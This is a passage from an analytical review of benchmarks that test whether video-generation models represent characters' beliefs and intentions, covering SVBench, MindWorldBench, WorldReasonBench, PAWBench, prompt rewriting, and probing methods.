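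Early tests of this kind used networks that predict the next frame of a video. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses animations of simple shapes moving around a grid, in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. Each episode has eight short videos in which one shape, the agent, behaves consistently, followed by a ninth that ends in either an expected or an unexpected way.

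In the preference task, the agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, and that object is always in roughly the same place. The two objects then swap places. If the agent wants that object, it should go to the object's new place. An observer that has learned only where the agent usually goes will expect it to return to the old place, where the other object now is.

Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so psychologists use looking time to measure surprise. Gandhi and colleagues measured a network's surprise as its largest prediction error on any frame of the ninth video. The network passed if this error was larger for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, which would happen half the time by chance.

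They trained a video predictor on about 22,000 simpler episodes. The table compares it with a later program that represents goals explicitly. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) built that program for the same tasks in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*.

| What the observer should expect | Video predictor | Program with explicit goals |
|---|---|---|
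| An agent keeps going to the object it prefers | 47.6% | 99.7% |
| One agent's preference doesn't apply to another agent | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| An agent settles for the other object only if it can't reach its favourite | 74.0% | 99.7% |
| An agent that has been efficient takes an efficient path | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| An agent that has wandered may keep wandering | 50.1% | 96.6% |
| An agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its way | 62.9% | 99.7% |

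A simple rule, that agents take the shortest path to the nearest object, would explain most of the predictor's scores. In about 70% of preference trials, it predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. Its training had included agents with consistent preferences, but in those episodes both objects were right beside the agent. The network didn't generalize the preferences to longer journeys.

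The program of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues uses the eight opening videos to estimate which object an agent prefers and how efficiently it moves. It then calculates the probability that the agent in position s will make move a:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s, a′))

Here Q is minus the effort needed to reach the goal through that move, and β is the agent's efficiency. If β is zero, the agent moves at random. If it is large, the agent almost always takes the path that requires the least effort. The program lowers β for an agent that has wandered, so it no longer predicts that the agent will move efficiently. The program had an advantage over the video predictor because the researchers gave it the positions of the shapes, so it didn't have to find them in the pixels. Its success shows that a program with explicit goals can pass these tests, but a network might also pass without them.

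In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) gave six of the tasks to 11-month-olds over Zoom. In the larger of their two experiments (58 infants), infants looked reliably longer at the unexpected ending in only two tasks, those about preferred objects and efficient paths. The preference result was barely significant (p = 0.049). The researchers concluded that the networks lacked principles that infants possess, which is a fair reading of the preference task. Across all six tasks, though, a hypothetical observer that was never surprised would have matched the infants better than any of the three networks did, partly because the infants' reactions were weak.

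Hein and Diepold (2022), in *Comparing Intuitions About Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, used a newer kind of network, a video transformer, which matched the infants more closely than earlier networks but tended to exploit peculiarities of its training data. Researchers now apply the surprise method to larger video models, mostly to test their grasp of physics. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) warns that a single surprise score for a whole scene may not show whether the model reacted to the impossible event or to some other difference. A test of preferences could have the same problem if a network's largest error came from how a shape was drawn.

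Gandhi and colleagues noted that their tasks cover what agents want and intend but not what they see or believe. They suggested a false-belief benchmark as a next step.

### SVBench: thirty experiments from psychology

*SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, was the first benchmark of social reasoning for video generators. It included false belief, but only in its supplement. The benchmark turned 30 classic psychology experiments into prompts. One language model summarised each experiment, a second wrote scenes based on it, and a third checked the scenes, removing words such as "realizes" and "feels sad" and anything that stated the outcome. In one prompt, a woman keeps reaching for a pen under a table while a boy watches. The prompt doesn't mention help, so the video model has to add it.

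Only 15 of the experiments fit into a clip of five to ten seconds, and these make up the main results. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each clip by answering five yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the clip show the behaviour that the experiment is about?
2. Does it match the prompt?
3. Do the characters react to each other in a way that makes sense?
4. Are cues such as gaze and gesture clear?
5. Is the picture stable and plausible?

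A model's score is its share of yes answers. The table gives the overall results for all eight models and their results on three tasks about helping or comforting.

| Model | Overall | Comforting a crying child | Fetching something out of reach | Helping based on what someone can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro | 79.6% | 100.0% | 62.2% | 84.4% |
| Veo 3.1 | 72.4% | 100.0% | 48.9% | 53.3% |
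| Hailuo 02 | 56.4% | 80.0% | 68.9% | 42.2% |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 52.2% | 76.0% | 55.6% | 42.2% |
| Wan 2.2 | 48.3% | 66.7% | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| LongCat-Video | 39.2% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| HunyuanVideo | 30.8% | 24.0% | 31.1% | 24.4% |
| LTX 1.0 | 27.6% | 20.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% |

A sharp clip that followed the prompt could earn two or three of the five points even if nobody in it helped, so Sora 2 Pro's 79.6% is not the share of clips in which its characters behaved correctly. In one failed clip, a woman's gaze was supposed to draw a man's attention to a drawer, but the two just talked to each other. The clip still scored 20% because the picture was plausible.

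Behaviour rules could explain the perfect scores on comforting. In the easy version of one scene, a girl cries over a dropped ice cream while a woman kneels in front of her with open arms, so the prompt nearly describes the hug. The hard version is a better test because the woman is only sitting at the other end of the bench. But adults comfort crying children in many films, and a model could learn this pattern without representing the girl's sadness.

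Helping that depends on what another person can see is more relevant to theory of mind, because the helper has to take that person's view into account. The two best models also differed most on this task, with 84.4% for Sora 2 Pro and 53.3% for Veo 3.1. Every score for the task is a multiple of 1/45, which suggests nine clips per model with five answers per clip. Sora 2 Pro's score would then be 38 out of 45 and Veo's 24. The published table doesn't show which questions produced the gap. Veo may have lost points because its characters ignored what others could see, or because the videos departed from the prompt.

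Peng and colleagues also varied how many cues each prompt contained. Hailuo's average fell from 62.6% on easy prompts to 49.8% on hard ones, and Kling's fell from 58.0% to 44.6%. Sora 2 Pro's average rose from 73.8% to 79.4%, and Veo's rose from 66.6% to 75.8%. The researchers attributed this to stronger social reasoning in the two leading models. They also gave another reason, that a prompt with more cues contains more details for the model to get wrong. That could explain the rise without any social reasoning. Separate results for the five questions would help to show which explanation is right.

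When people scored a sample of 160 clips, they were stricter than Gemini on the experiment's main behaviour and on whether the characters' reactions made sense. The published scores may therefore overstate the models' performance on the measures most relevant to theory of mind.

### The Sally-Anne test that the best models never took

Peng and colleagues concluded that even the strongest models "fail systematically on belief-based inference", but nothing in the main results supports this. The benchmark has five experiments on reasoning about mental states, including the Sally-Anne test, and the researchers classified all five as too long for the main comparison. Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 have no scores on any of them.

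The supplement to *SVBench* reports results for the long experiments, but from three other models that specialise in longer videos. Each model made 30-second clips, apparently three for each experiment.

| Model | Sally-Anne test | All 15 long experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Forcing | 40.0% | 17.8% |
| LongLive | 33.3% | 22.7% |
| Skyreels-v2 | 6.7% | 20.4% |

Assuming three clips with five questions each, Self-Forcing earned six points out of 15, LongLive five and Skyreels-v2 one. These scores are low, but two of the three models did better on the Sally-Anne test than on the long experiments overall. All three scored 6.7% on an experiment about recognising a failed attempt, which doesn't require attributing a false belief. These models struggle with long scenes of almost every kind, so the results are poor evidence of a special difficulty with belief.

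The one failure that the supplement describes in detail has the same problem, because the model didn't create the situation that the test needs. In the intended scene, a woman puts a toy mouse in a blue shoe box and leaves, and a girl then moves it to a red bag. In LongLive's clip, the woman never leaves the room, so she has no reason to hold a false belief. The toy is also still in the blue box at the end, so looking there would be correct whether she acted on her belief or on the facts.

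The supplement also criticises the clip because the woman neither checks the red bag nor reacts to the toy's absence. But a woman who falsely believes the toy is still in the blue box should look there first, so checking the bag straight away would have been a mistake. A useful score would record where she looks first and count only clips in which she left and the toy moved.

### MindWorldBench: prompts that state a belief

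*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) avoids long scenes by putting the mental state in the prompt. The model receives a picture as the first frame and a text describing what the person in it believes, wants or has noticed, but not what the person does. In the paper's example, a man believes an object is in a box that is actually empty, and the model should show him opening the box.

The benchmark contains 372 pictures and 744 prompts, which the researchers selected from more than 2,000 candidates. The prompts form counterfactual pairs, which differ in only one factor. For example, two prompts might share a picture, but one gives the man a true belief about where the object is and the other gives him a false one. Because the picture is the same, the lighting, furniture and man's starting pose can't explain a difference in what he does.

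Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the person did what the mental state implied (intention accuracy) and whether the scene stayed consistent with the facts. For example, an empty box should still be empty even if the person expects it to be full.

| Model | Visual quality (1–5) | Intention accuracy | Scene consistent with the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 3.8 | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Kling V3 | 4.1 | 47.2% | 66.3% |
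| Wan 2.6 | 4.2 | 39.0% | 59.9% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 4.3 | 29.3% | 52.9% |
| Wan 2.2 | 4.4 | 28.7% | 54.0% |
| CogVideoX | 3.9 | 27.7% | 54.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 4.4 | 23.0% | 68.3% |
| LongCat-Video | 4.4 | 22.2% | 65.1% |
| Runway Gen-4 | 4.0 | 18.6% | 49.4% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 3.8 | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| LTX 2.3 | 4.3 | 11.9% | 58.7% |

As with physics, how good a video looks is a poor guide to whether the events in it make sense. Veo 3.1 had the best intention accuracy but tied for the lowest visual quality score. LTX 2.3 looked better but had the worst intention accuracy.

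HunyuanVideo 1.5 kept the scene consistent most often, but its characters took the correct action in fewer than a quarter of the clips. These results are compatible because a scene usually stays consistent when nobody in it does anything relevant.

Each picture has a pair of prompts that call for different actions. A model that ignored the text about the person's mind and generated the same one of these actions for both prompts would be right once and wrong once, so its intention score would be 50%. Only Veo scored higher, by less than ten points. The other ten models scored lower, partly because many of their clips contained neither action. A clip in which a man merely stands beside a box provides little evidence about whether the model used his belief.

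### Omniscient bias

Li and colleagues named one kind of failure "omniscient bias", in which a character acts on the facts instead of his beliefs. Younger children expect Sally to do this in the Sally-Anne test, and a diffusion model might be especially prone to this error because it denoises the whole clip at once.

The researchers described this bias as frequent and as a critical challenge for future models, but they didn't report the share of false-belief prompts on which the character acted on the facts instead of the false belief. Intention accuracy doesn't give this share, because it also counts a clip as wrong when the character does nothing or something irrelevant. Veo failed on 41.7% of the belief prompts, so at most 41.7% of its belief clips could show omniscient bias, and the true share could be much lower.

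The scores for different mental states also give little sign that false belief is the main obstacle. Veo scored 58.3% on prompts about belief, 58.6% on those about perception and 61.6% on those about desire. Omniscient bias should lower the belief score in particular, because a character who wants tea rather than coffee can act on that desire without ignoring any facts. If a third of the prompts concern belief, the gap between belief and desire is about eight prompts, which could easily be chance. Veo could still be weak on false beliefs, since the belief prompts may include true beliefs, for which acting on the facts is correct. Separate scores for true and false beliefs would show whether it is.

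### Pairs that don't fit the main table

The counterfactual pairs should be better evidence than the single prompts. If the two prompts in a pair call for different actions, a model that generates the same action for both will never get both right, and one that picks between the two actions at random will get both right 25% of the time. Li and colleagues reported that Veo got both right in 54.2% of pairs, Wan 2.6 in 51.1% and Kling in 50.0%, compared with 8.3% for LTX 2.3. Taken at face value, the first three figures are fairly strong evidence that what the prompt said about the character's mind affected what he did.

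However, these figures can't come from the same set of prompts as the main table. Write b for the share of pairs with both answers right and o for the share with only one right. Accuracy over all the prompts in those pairs must then be

accuracy = b + o/2

Wan 2.6 got both answers right in 51.1% of pairs, so its accuracy on those prompts was at least 51.1%, but the main table lists it as 39.0%. Kling's accuracy was at least 50.0% on the pairs but is listed as 47.2% in the table. For LTX 2.3, Li and colleagues also reported that both answers were wrong in 47.9% of pairs. It got both right in 8.3% and one right in the remaining 43.8%, so its accuracy would be about 30% (8.3 + 21.9), compared with 11.9% in the table.

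One possible explanation is that the paired results cover only some of the pictures. Veo's 54.2% can't be a share of 372 pairs, because 201 pairs would be 54.0% and 202 would be 54.3%. It does match 26 out of 48, and LTX's two figures match 4 and 23 out of 48. If the researchers did use about 48 pairs, the results are much less precise than the size of the benchmark suggests, and we don't know how they chose the pairs.

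Another set of results has a similar mismatch. Wan 2.2 supposedly got both the action and the scene right in 34.8% of clips, but its intention accuracy over all prompts was 28.7%. Until Li and colleagues explain which clips each analysis used, the main table is the safer source for comparing models, and the pairs are only suggestive.

### Being told a belief and working it out

Even a perfect score on MindWorldBench would cover only one of the two steps in the Sally-Anne test. A child taking that test has to work out what Sally believes and then predict where she will look. MindWorldBench gives the model the belief, so the model only has to turn it into an action.

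Li and colleagues describe the task as a chain that runs from the mental state M to an intention I, from the intention to an action A, and from the action to the video V. With W for the scene in the first frame, their formula is

p(V | W, M) = p(V | W, A) p(A | I) p(I | M)

Strictly, we should sum this over every possible intention and action. The result no longer depends on intention, as when we forecast a feint, and relates only the scene, the words about the character's mind and the video. A model could learn that relation directly, since captions and stories often connect "he thinks his keys are in the drawer" with a man opening a drawer. A language model that expands the prompt may also add the missing action.

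Applied to the feint, this method would start with a picture of two men squaring up. One prompt would say that the defender thinks his opponent is about to hit him in the face, and the other would say that he expects a feint. If he covered up in the first clip and stepped in to counter in the second, the model would have used the description of his belief. But it wouldn't have had to infer that he expected a feint from his having watched his opponent rehearse.

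SVBench's prompts come closer to testing that, because they describe only what people do and the model must supply the rest. But none of its 15 short tasks involves a false belief. Neither benchmark has tested the leading models on the full Sally-Anne problem, in which the model must work out from events that a character is mistaken and then make her act on the mistake.

### Questions about a picture

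Some scenes in a third benchmark, *WorldReasonBench*, also require inference, though about simpler things than false belief. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave 11 video models a first frame and, in many cases, a question about what happens next. In one social scene, a man notices that a woman has dropped her wallet. In others, someone jumps a queue, or a man sees a woman struggling with boxes. The prompts don't specify whether anyone will help or object.

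A language model that accepts video then answered questions about each clip, and another step compared those answers with the expected ones. The main score combines the share of correct answers, Acc, with the accuracy d on questions about the order of events and their causes:

score = Acc^0.8 × d^0.2

The second term lowers the score of a clip that looks right in still frames but gets the events wrong.

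| Model | Correct answers, social scenes | Score, social scenes | Score, whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 60.0% | 57.9 | 34.3 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 60.0% | 50.4 | 39.8 |
| Wan 2.6 | 30.0% | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 32.0% | 29.1 | 35.3 |
| Kling | 26.7% | 22.9 | 32.7 |

Wu and colleagues compared models on too few social scenes to show which is better at them. Only 15 of the benchmark's 436 cases are social scenes, and only six of those are in the smaller set used for the comparison. Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0 scored far higher on social scenes than the other commercial models, and higher than they did on the whole benchmark. But the published averages suggest that each had only two social clips scored, while Veo had five. Two clips with five questions each would give ten answers, of which each model got six right, so a single unlucky clip could have changed the ranking.

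The comparison across the whole benchmark is more reliable. Wu and colleagues gave several models a second version of each prompt with hints about how the scene should change. The share of correct answers rose from 35.1% to 45.4% for an eight-second version of Sora 2, and by 10 to 15 percentage points for the open models. The models could therefore depict some outcomes that they didn't produce without the hints. We would expect this if part of the difficulty is working out what happens next, but the hints may also have helped by making the request clearer. The comparison covers physics, mathematics and charts as well as people, so it doesn't show how much hints help with social scenes.

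Veo's results vary widely between benchmarks. It came first on MindWorldBench and second on SVBench, but the faster version did poorly on the few social scenes that Wu and colleagues tested. The tasks, versions and judges all differ, so the results don't give a single ranking of these models on theory of mind.

These benchmarks also provide little evidence about the newest models. MindWorldBench included Seedance 1.5 Pro but not Seedance 2.0, which made the rooftop fight. Among these benchmarks, only WorldReasonBench has social results for Seedance 2.0. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a belief test of Seedance 2.5. A newer model might do much better, as Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 did than the open models in SVBench. To show that it handles false belief better, researchers would need to report how often its characters act on their false beliefs, how often they act on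 the facts, and how often they do neither.

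## Why results from generated video are hard to interpret

Even if we knew exactly how often characters in generated videos act on their false beliefs, we wouldn't know which part of the system inferred those beliefs. A commercial video service contains several models, and a language model may process the user's prompt before the video model does. Failures are also ambiguous, because a model can predict an action correctly but fail to draw it.

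### When a language model rewrites the prompt

Suppose a user types: "A boxer watches his opponent practise a fake punch. They fight, and the opponent throws it." A language model that expands the prompt might add that the boxer recognises the fake and counters. The video model then only has to draw a counterpunch. The language model could also put back the words about mental states that SVBench removed from its prompts.

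Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Video*, measured how much this step can contribute. They had Sora 2 solve written problems by showing the working on screen and speaking the answer. On one set of maths problems, 92% of the spoken answers were correct. They couldn't turn off any rewriting inside Sora 2, so they ran a similar test on Alibaba's Wan 2.5, which has a setting to turn rewriting off. The table gives the share of videos whose last frame showed the right answer.

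| Problems | Rewriting on | Rewriting off |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 78.4% | 0.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| University questions with pictures (MMMU) | 47.0% | 2.0% |

The rewriter had solved the problems and passed the solutions on. Tong and colleagues suspected that the same happens in Sora 2. In 115 problems that Sora 2 had answered correctly, they found that the written working was completely correct in only 14% and unreadable or illogical in 43%. This fits their suspicion, although video models also write badly when they are given the right text to copy.

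A language model's advantage over a video model is much larger in arithmetic than in predicting that someone will comfort a crying child, because plenty of footage shows people doing that. The experiment therefore shows that a rewriter can supply the entire answer, but it doesn't show that one did so in the social benchmarks.

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google tested the company's Veo 3 on 62 kinds of visual task through a service that uses a language model to rewrite prompts. They acknowledged that the language model had probably solved some of the tasks, such as sudoku, and treated the rewriter and the video model as one system. They also gave three important tasks to a language model alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It couldn't reliably steer a robot, solve a maze or complete a symmetrical pattern from the picture, so the video model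 probably contributed to Veo's successes on those tasks.

That check wouldn't help with the Sally-Anne test, because language models pass it easily. Researchers would have to remove the rewriter, which they can do most reliably by running an open-weight model themselves on a fixed prompt. But the open models did worse than the leading commercial ones on SVBench, so this approach excludes the models most likely to pass. A result that depends on the rewriter can still show what the whole product can do, but it isn't evidence that theory of mind emerged from training on video.

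### What the text encoder may contribute

Even without a rewriter, the prompt passes through a text encoder, a network that turns words into the numbers that guide the denoising. Developers often use a pretrained language model as the encoder. If the prompt describes Anne moving Sally's marble, the encoder's output might already contain the information that Sally's belief is now false, and the video model could use that information without having inferred it.

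Language models do compute something of this kind. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between words, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One group of heads tracked whether a representation no longer matched the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared for outdated photographs, so it isn't specific to minds, though the researchers left open whether the model also has a mechanism just for beliefs.

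When Tong and colleagues turned off prompt rewriting, Wan 2.5's scores on maths problems fell almost to zero. The model presumably still had its text encoder, so the encoder evidently couldn't solve the problems on its own. But it might be able to work out where Sally thinks her marble is, because that takes fewer steps.

To reduce this problem, researchers could show the events instead of describing them. They would give the model footage of Sally leaving and Anne moving the marble, with a prompt stating only that Sally comes back and looks for it. The encoder then couldn't infer her belief from the text. Researchers would also have to keep prompt rewriting off, since some rewriters take the picture as input too.

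### Kosinski, Ullman and familiar tests

Famous tests may also appear in the training data, both as text and as filmed demonstrations. The same worry dominated an earlier dispute over the psychologist Michal Kosinski's 2023 claim that theory of mind had emerged in language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says that a research assistant who didn't know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Kosinski compared 11 models with children, and Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds.

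Tomer Ullman, one of Hu's co-authors, had already replied to the original claim by making small changes to such stories. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and someone who reads the label expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the person believed it contained chocolate, even though she could see the popcorn.

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested 15 language models more systematically. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious movements. All of Kosinski's stories contained a false belief, so a model could have passed by always choosing the answer that didn't match the facts. Shapira and colleagues added stories in which the person's belief was true, as well as alterations like Ullman's, including one in which a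 trustworthy friend tells the person what is really in the container. The models did worse on the altered stories. On a separate test of recognising tactless remarks, the best model scored lower than a program that always gave the most common answer.

The dispute shows that new wording isn't enough to rule out shortcuts. Tong and colleagues changed the numbers in maths problems to check whether Sora 2 had memorised them, and its accuracy hardly changed. That rules out memorised answers, but Sora 2 could still get the right answer from a learned pattern for that type of problem or from a rewriter. Ullman's alterations are more demanding because they keep the familiar plot and change the correct ending. A video version could have Anne move the marble to a glass box in plain view. Sally should then go to the glass box, but a model that copied the usual ending would send her to the basket.

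By 2026 the leading language models could handle most of these alterations. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested models that reason in writing before they answer, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1. All three passed every Sally-Anne story, including those about beliefs about beliefs, and handled most of a newly written set of alterations. But nearly every model failed on two kinds of alteration. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. Presumably the catch is that Adu would see the flower as he came in, which the researchers thought was obvious only to someone who pictures the room. They concluded that reasoning had made the models more reliable without giving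 them a new form of theory of mind.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with a game instead of stories. Two copies of a model, each playing someone with a particular profession, had to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. When only one player knew the other's profession, that player should have picked the word that suited the uninformed partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always did, but most of the 14 models coordinated as expected in only 20–30% of such games. When neither player knew the other's profession, the best choice was a common word unrelated to either profession. Even Gemini did poorly at this unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew.

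Researchers still disagree about what such results mean. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) says that most authors are sceptical. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) calls the question contested and describes a study of 41 open-weight models in which larger models were more sensitive to what characters knew. Statistical patterns in language did not fully account for how people respond to the same cues. Kosinski correctly expected models to pass these tests, but passing the standard versions proved little, as Ullman argued. Video models haven't yet been tested on a comparable set of altered versions.

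### Failures with other causes

A video model may also fail a test of theory of mind for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. A clip of a few seconds has little time to show a character leaving, missing an event and returning. If the model draws a defender's eyes badly, viewers can't tell whether he saw the rehearsal, and if it draws hands badly, a feint may look like a wave.

Video models often fail to show an event even when the prompt explicitly asks for it. In *PAWBench* (2026), Pu, Zhuo and colleagues gave four video models prompts that specified exactly how each scene should end, such as which way a pencil should fall. The models produced the requested ending in only 37.6% to 58.1% of clips. Veo 3.1's intention accuracy of 59.5% on MindWorldBench could therefore reflect trouble generating actions as much as trouble with beliefs, although the two benchmarks used different models and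 scenes.

Alongside the prompts that give a man a true or a false belief, researchers could include a third that simply has him open the box. This would help separate failures to render the action from failures to get from the belief to the action. Suppose he opens the box in 57% of clips when the prompt includes only his belief that his keys are inside. If he opens it in 60% of clips with the third prompt, almost all the failures come from rendering. If he opens it in 95%, most of them arise between the belief and the action.

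The wording of a prompt can affect the result as much as its content. When Wiedemer and colleagues tried different instructions for completing a symmetrical pattern, the best and worst differed by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random patterns. Researchers should choose several wordings in advance and report the results for all of them. Otherwise, whether a model appears to understand belief could depend on how a single prompt was phrased.

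### Fifty clips of the same scene

A video model starts from random noise, so the same prompt produces a different clip each time. Wiedemer and colleagues made 12 clips per task for their survey of Veo's abilities and took any success as a sign that the model could do the task. This is reasonable for a maze, which random movement rarely solves. But if Sally chose between the basket and the box at random, there would be a 99.98% chance that at least one of the 12 clips was correct.

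Pu and colleagues built PAWBench to compare whole distributions of outcomes. They gave 11 video models 50 scenes and generated 50 clips of each from the same picture and prompt. In half the scenes, such as a coin toss, the correct probabilities are known. The researchers measured how far a model's frequencies p differed from the correct probabilities q with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

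Here y ranges over the possible outcomes. A coin that lands heads in 70% of clips has a distance of 0.20. Although any single clip might look fine, the 11 models had an average distance of 0.31, compared with about 0.08 expected from sampling error alone.

The other scenes have a known list of possible outcomes but no known probabilities. In the scenes that involve living things, such as a dog trying to reach a toy behind a bar, the models showed on average only 36% to 60% of the possible reactions across their 50 clips. A generated character's usual response may therefore reflect the model's tendency to generate a narrow range of reactions more than anything about the character's situation.

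An experiment with pencils shows how such a habit can look like understanding. Pu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Wan 2.2 on videos of falling pencils, varying the share of pencils that fell left from copy to copy. They tested each copy on an upright pencil, which should fall left half the time, and on one already leaning left, which should always fall left. The table includes only clips with a readable outcome.

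| Left falls in training | Upright pencil fell left | Leaning pencil fell left |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 of 37 | 17 of 34 |
| 50% | 25 of 34 | 30 of 37 |
| 80% | 48 of 49 | 50 of 50 |

The last copy was perfect on the leaning pencil, but only because it made nearly every pencil fall left. Likewise, a model whose boxers always counter would seem to know when a boxer expects a feint. We can detect this by comparing matched prompts:

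Δ = P(counter | saw the rehearsal) − P(counter | did not see it)

A model that always counters has a Δ of zero. Suppose the true probabilities are 60% and 20%, so Δ is 40 points. With three clips per prompt, the standard error of the estimate is 37 points, too large to reliably distinguish Δ from zero. The standard error falls to 18 points with 12 clips per prompt and to 9 with 50. Fifty clips are enough to detect the difference clearly.

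A difference could still come from something irrelevant in the prompt. In one PAWBench scene, a ball drops past a peg into one of two bins. Adding a sign that suggested an outcome changed where the ball went in several models' clips, although a sign can't affect the ball. A test of belief needs a similar control, such as a defender who has watched his opponent skip rope instead of rehearsing the feint. If he counters the feint just as often after that, the difference came from adding a scene rather than from what he learned by watching the rehearsal.

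### Judging what a character intended

A generated boxer has no intention beyond what the prompt gives him and what viewers read into the clip. If he stops a punch short, we can't ask him whether he meant to or misjudged the distance, as we could ask a real boxer. The shapes in PHASE, by contrast, have known goals. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that social scenes have no single correct version. Researchers can reduce the problem by stating the intention in the prompt and deciding, before generating any video, which visible actions would fit it.

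Researchers also can't ask a video model why a character acted, because it can only produce another clip. De Haan and colleagues gave language models full marks only if both their answer and their reasoning were correct. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With its reasoning turned off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but it changed its answer when the researchers asked why.

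Models that generate sound could have a character explain his actions, but the same model would be inventing the explanation. The explanation might also show better reasoning than his behaviour does, since *Thinking in Video* (2026) found that models express correct causal reasoning more reliably in words than in pictures. It would be better to continue the clip and see what he does next.

Large benchmarks usually use another AI model to judge the clips. In PAWBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with a panel of seven people on 81.3% of the 888 clips for which both gave a clear answer. Agreement was 91.7% when at least six of the seven people agreed. The judge only had to identify visible outcomes, such as which side of a coin was up. Deciding whether a man acted on a false belief is probably harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro, MindWorldBench's judge, had trouble in Rocca's game with what its partner didn't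 know. That is a good reason to check its judgments of the clips against people's, though it doesn't show that those judgments were wrong.

If a judge confuses the two possible actions in a fraction e of clips, whatever the prompt, the measured difference shrinks:

measured Δ = (1 − 2e) × true Δ

The disagreement rate in PAWBench is 18.7%. If a judge made errors at that rate regardless of the prompt, a true difference of 40 points would appear as 25. Errors that depend on the prompt are worse because they can create a difference where none exists. For example, a judge that has read "he expects a feint" may report a counterpunch when the arm movement is ambiguous.

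Judges should therefore answer a plain question, such as "What did the man on the left do first?", without seeing the prompt. Several human raters who don't know the hypothesis would be better still. SVBench's human check used ten raters, but some were project members.

### Content filters and fight scenes

Fights are hard to test because commercial services restrict violence. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes filters that check the prompt before generation and the video afterwards. At launch, Sora 2 also blocked videos of real people who hadn't consented, so it wasn't meant to produce videos like the one of Cruise and Pitt fighting.

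In OpenAI's own tests for violence and gore, the filters stopped 95.1% of unsafe videos and allowed 97.0% of acceptable ones. Most acceptable fights would pass the final check if they resembled the test cases. But these figures don't include prompts that the first filter refused. OpenAI didn't specify how many of those were for ordinary fights, or where a boxing match becomes unacceptable violence.

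Filters can also distort a test's results by removing some outcomes more often than others. Suppose the defender falls for a feint and takes a hard body blow in 50 of 100 clips, and counters in the other 50. If a filter removes 20 of the clips with the body blow, he counters in 50 of the remaining 80, or 63%. He now seems to see through the feint more often than not, although the model produced both outcomes equally often.

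Researchers using a commercial service should report every refusal, separately for each prompt in a matched pair. If a model's weights are open, they can run it without the provider's filters, although its developers may have removed violent footage from the training data. They could also test nonviolent deception, such as a basketball player faking a shot so that the defender jumps. The fake depends on the same kind of false belief as a feinted punch and is much less likely to trigger a filter.

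## Evidence from inside the models

Many of the problems with testing generated video come from judging a model only by its finished clips. Anyone who has a model's weights can also record its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it denoises a video, and check whether anything in them corresponds to what a character believes.

Researchers have probed video generators for physical quantities and language models for beliefs. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that probes a video generator for goals, intentions or beliefs. In the nearest work, MindWorldBench, Li and colleagues scored only the finished videos.

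### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from a model's activations. Suppose we want to know whether a video model's activations contain the speed of a rolling ball. We simulate clips in which we know the speed, run each one through the network and record the activations h at one layer, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. We then choose weights w and a constant b so that

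ŷ = w · h + b

comes as close as possible to the true speed y. Finally, we test the probe on clips that we didn't use to choose the weights. For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether Sally thinks her marble is in the basket, a further function turns the sum into a probability.

The usual score for a regression is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average speed. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Researchers keep probes simple on purpose. A large network trained on the activations might work out the speed for itself from the ball's positions, and we would learn little about the video model.

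Diffusion models generate video from noise, so researchers need another way to get activations for an existing clip. They can add noise to the clip's latent, as developers do in training, and run the network once, or they can run the generation procedure backwards, from the clip to the noise, and record the activations along the way.

### Why readable information may go unused

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model might not use it. Suppose the next layer responds only to one weighted sum of the activations, u · h. If we push the activations by an amount α in the probe's direction w, the next layer receives

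u · (h + αw) = u · h + α(u · w)

If u and w are perpendicular, u · w is zero and the push has no effect. So the probe could be perfectly accurate even if the quantity it measures made no difference to the clip.

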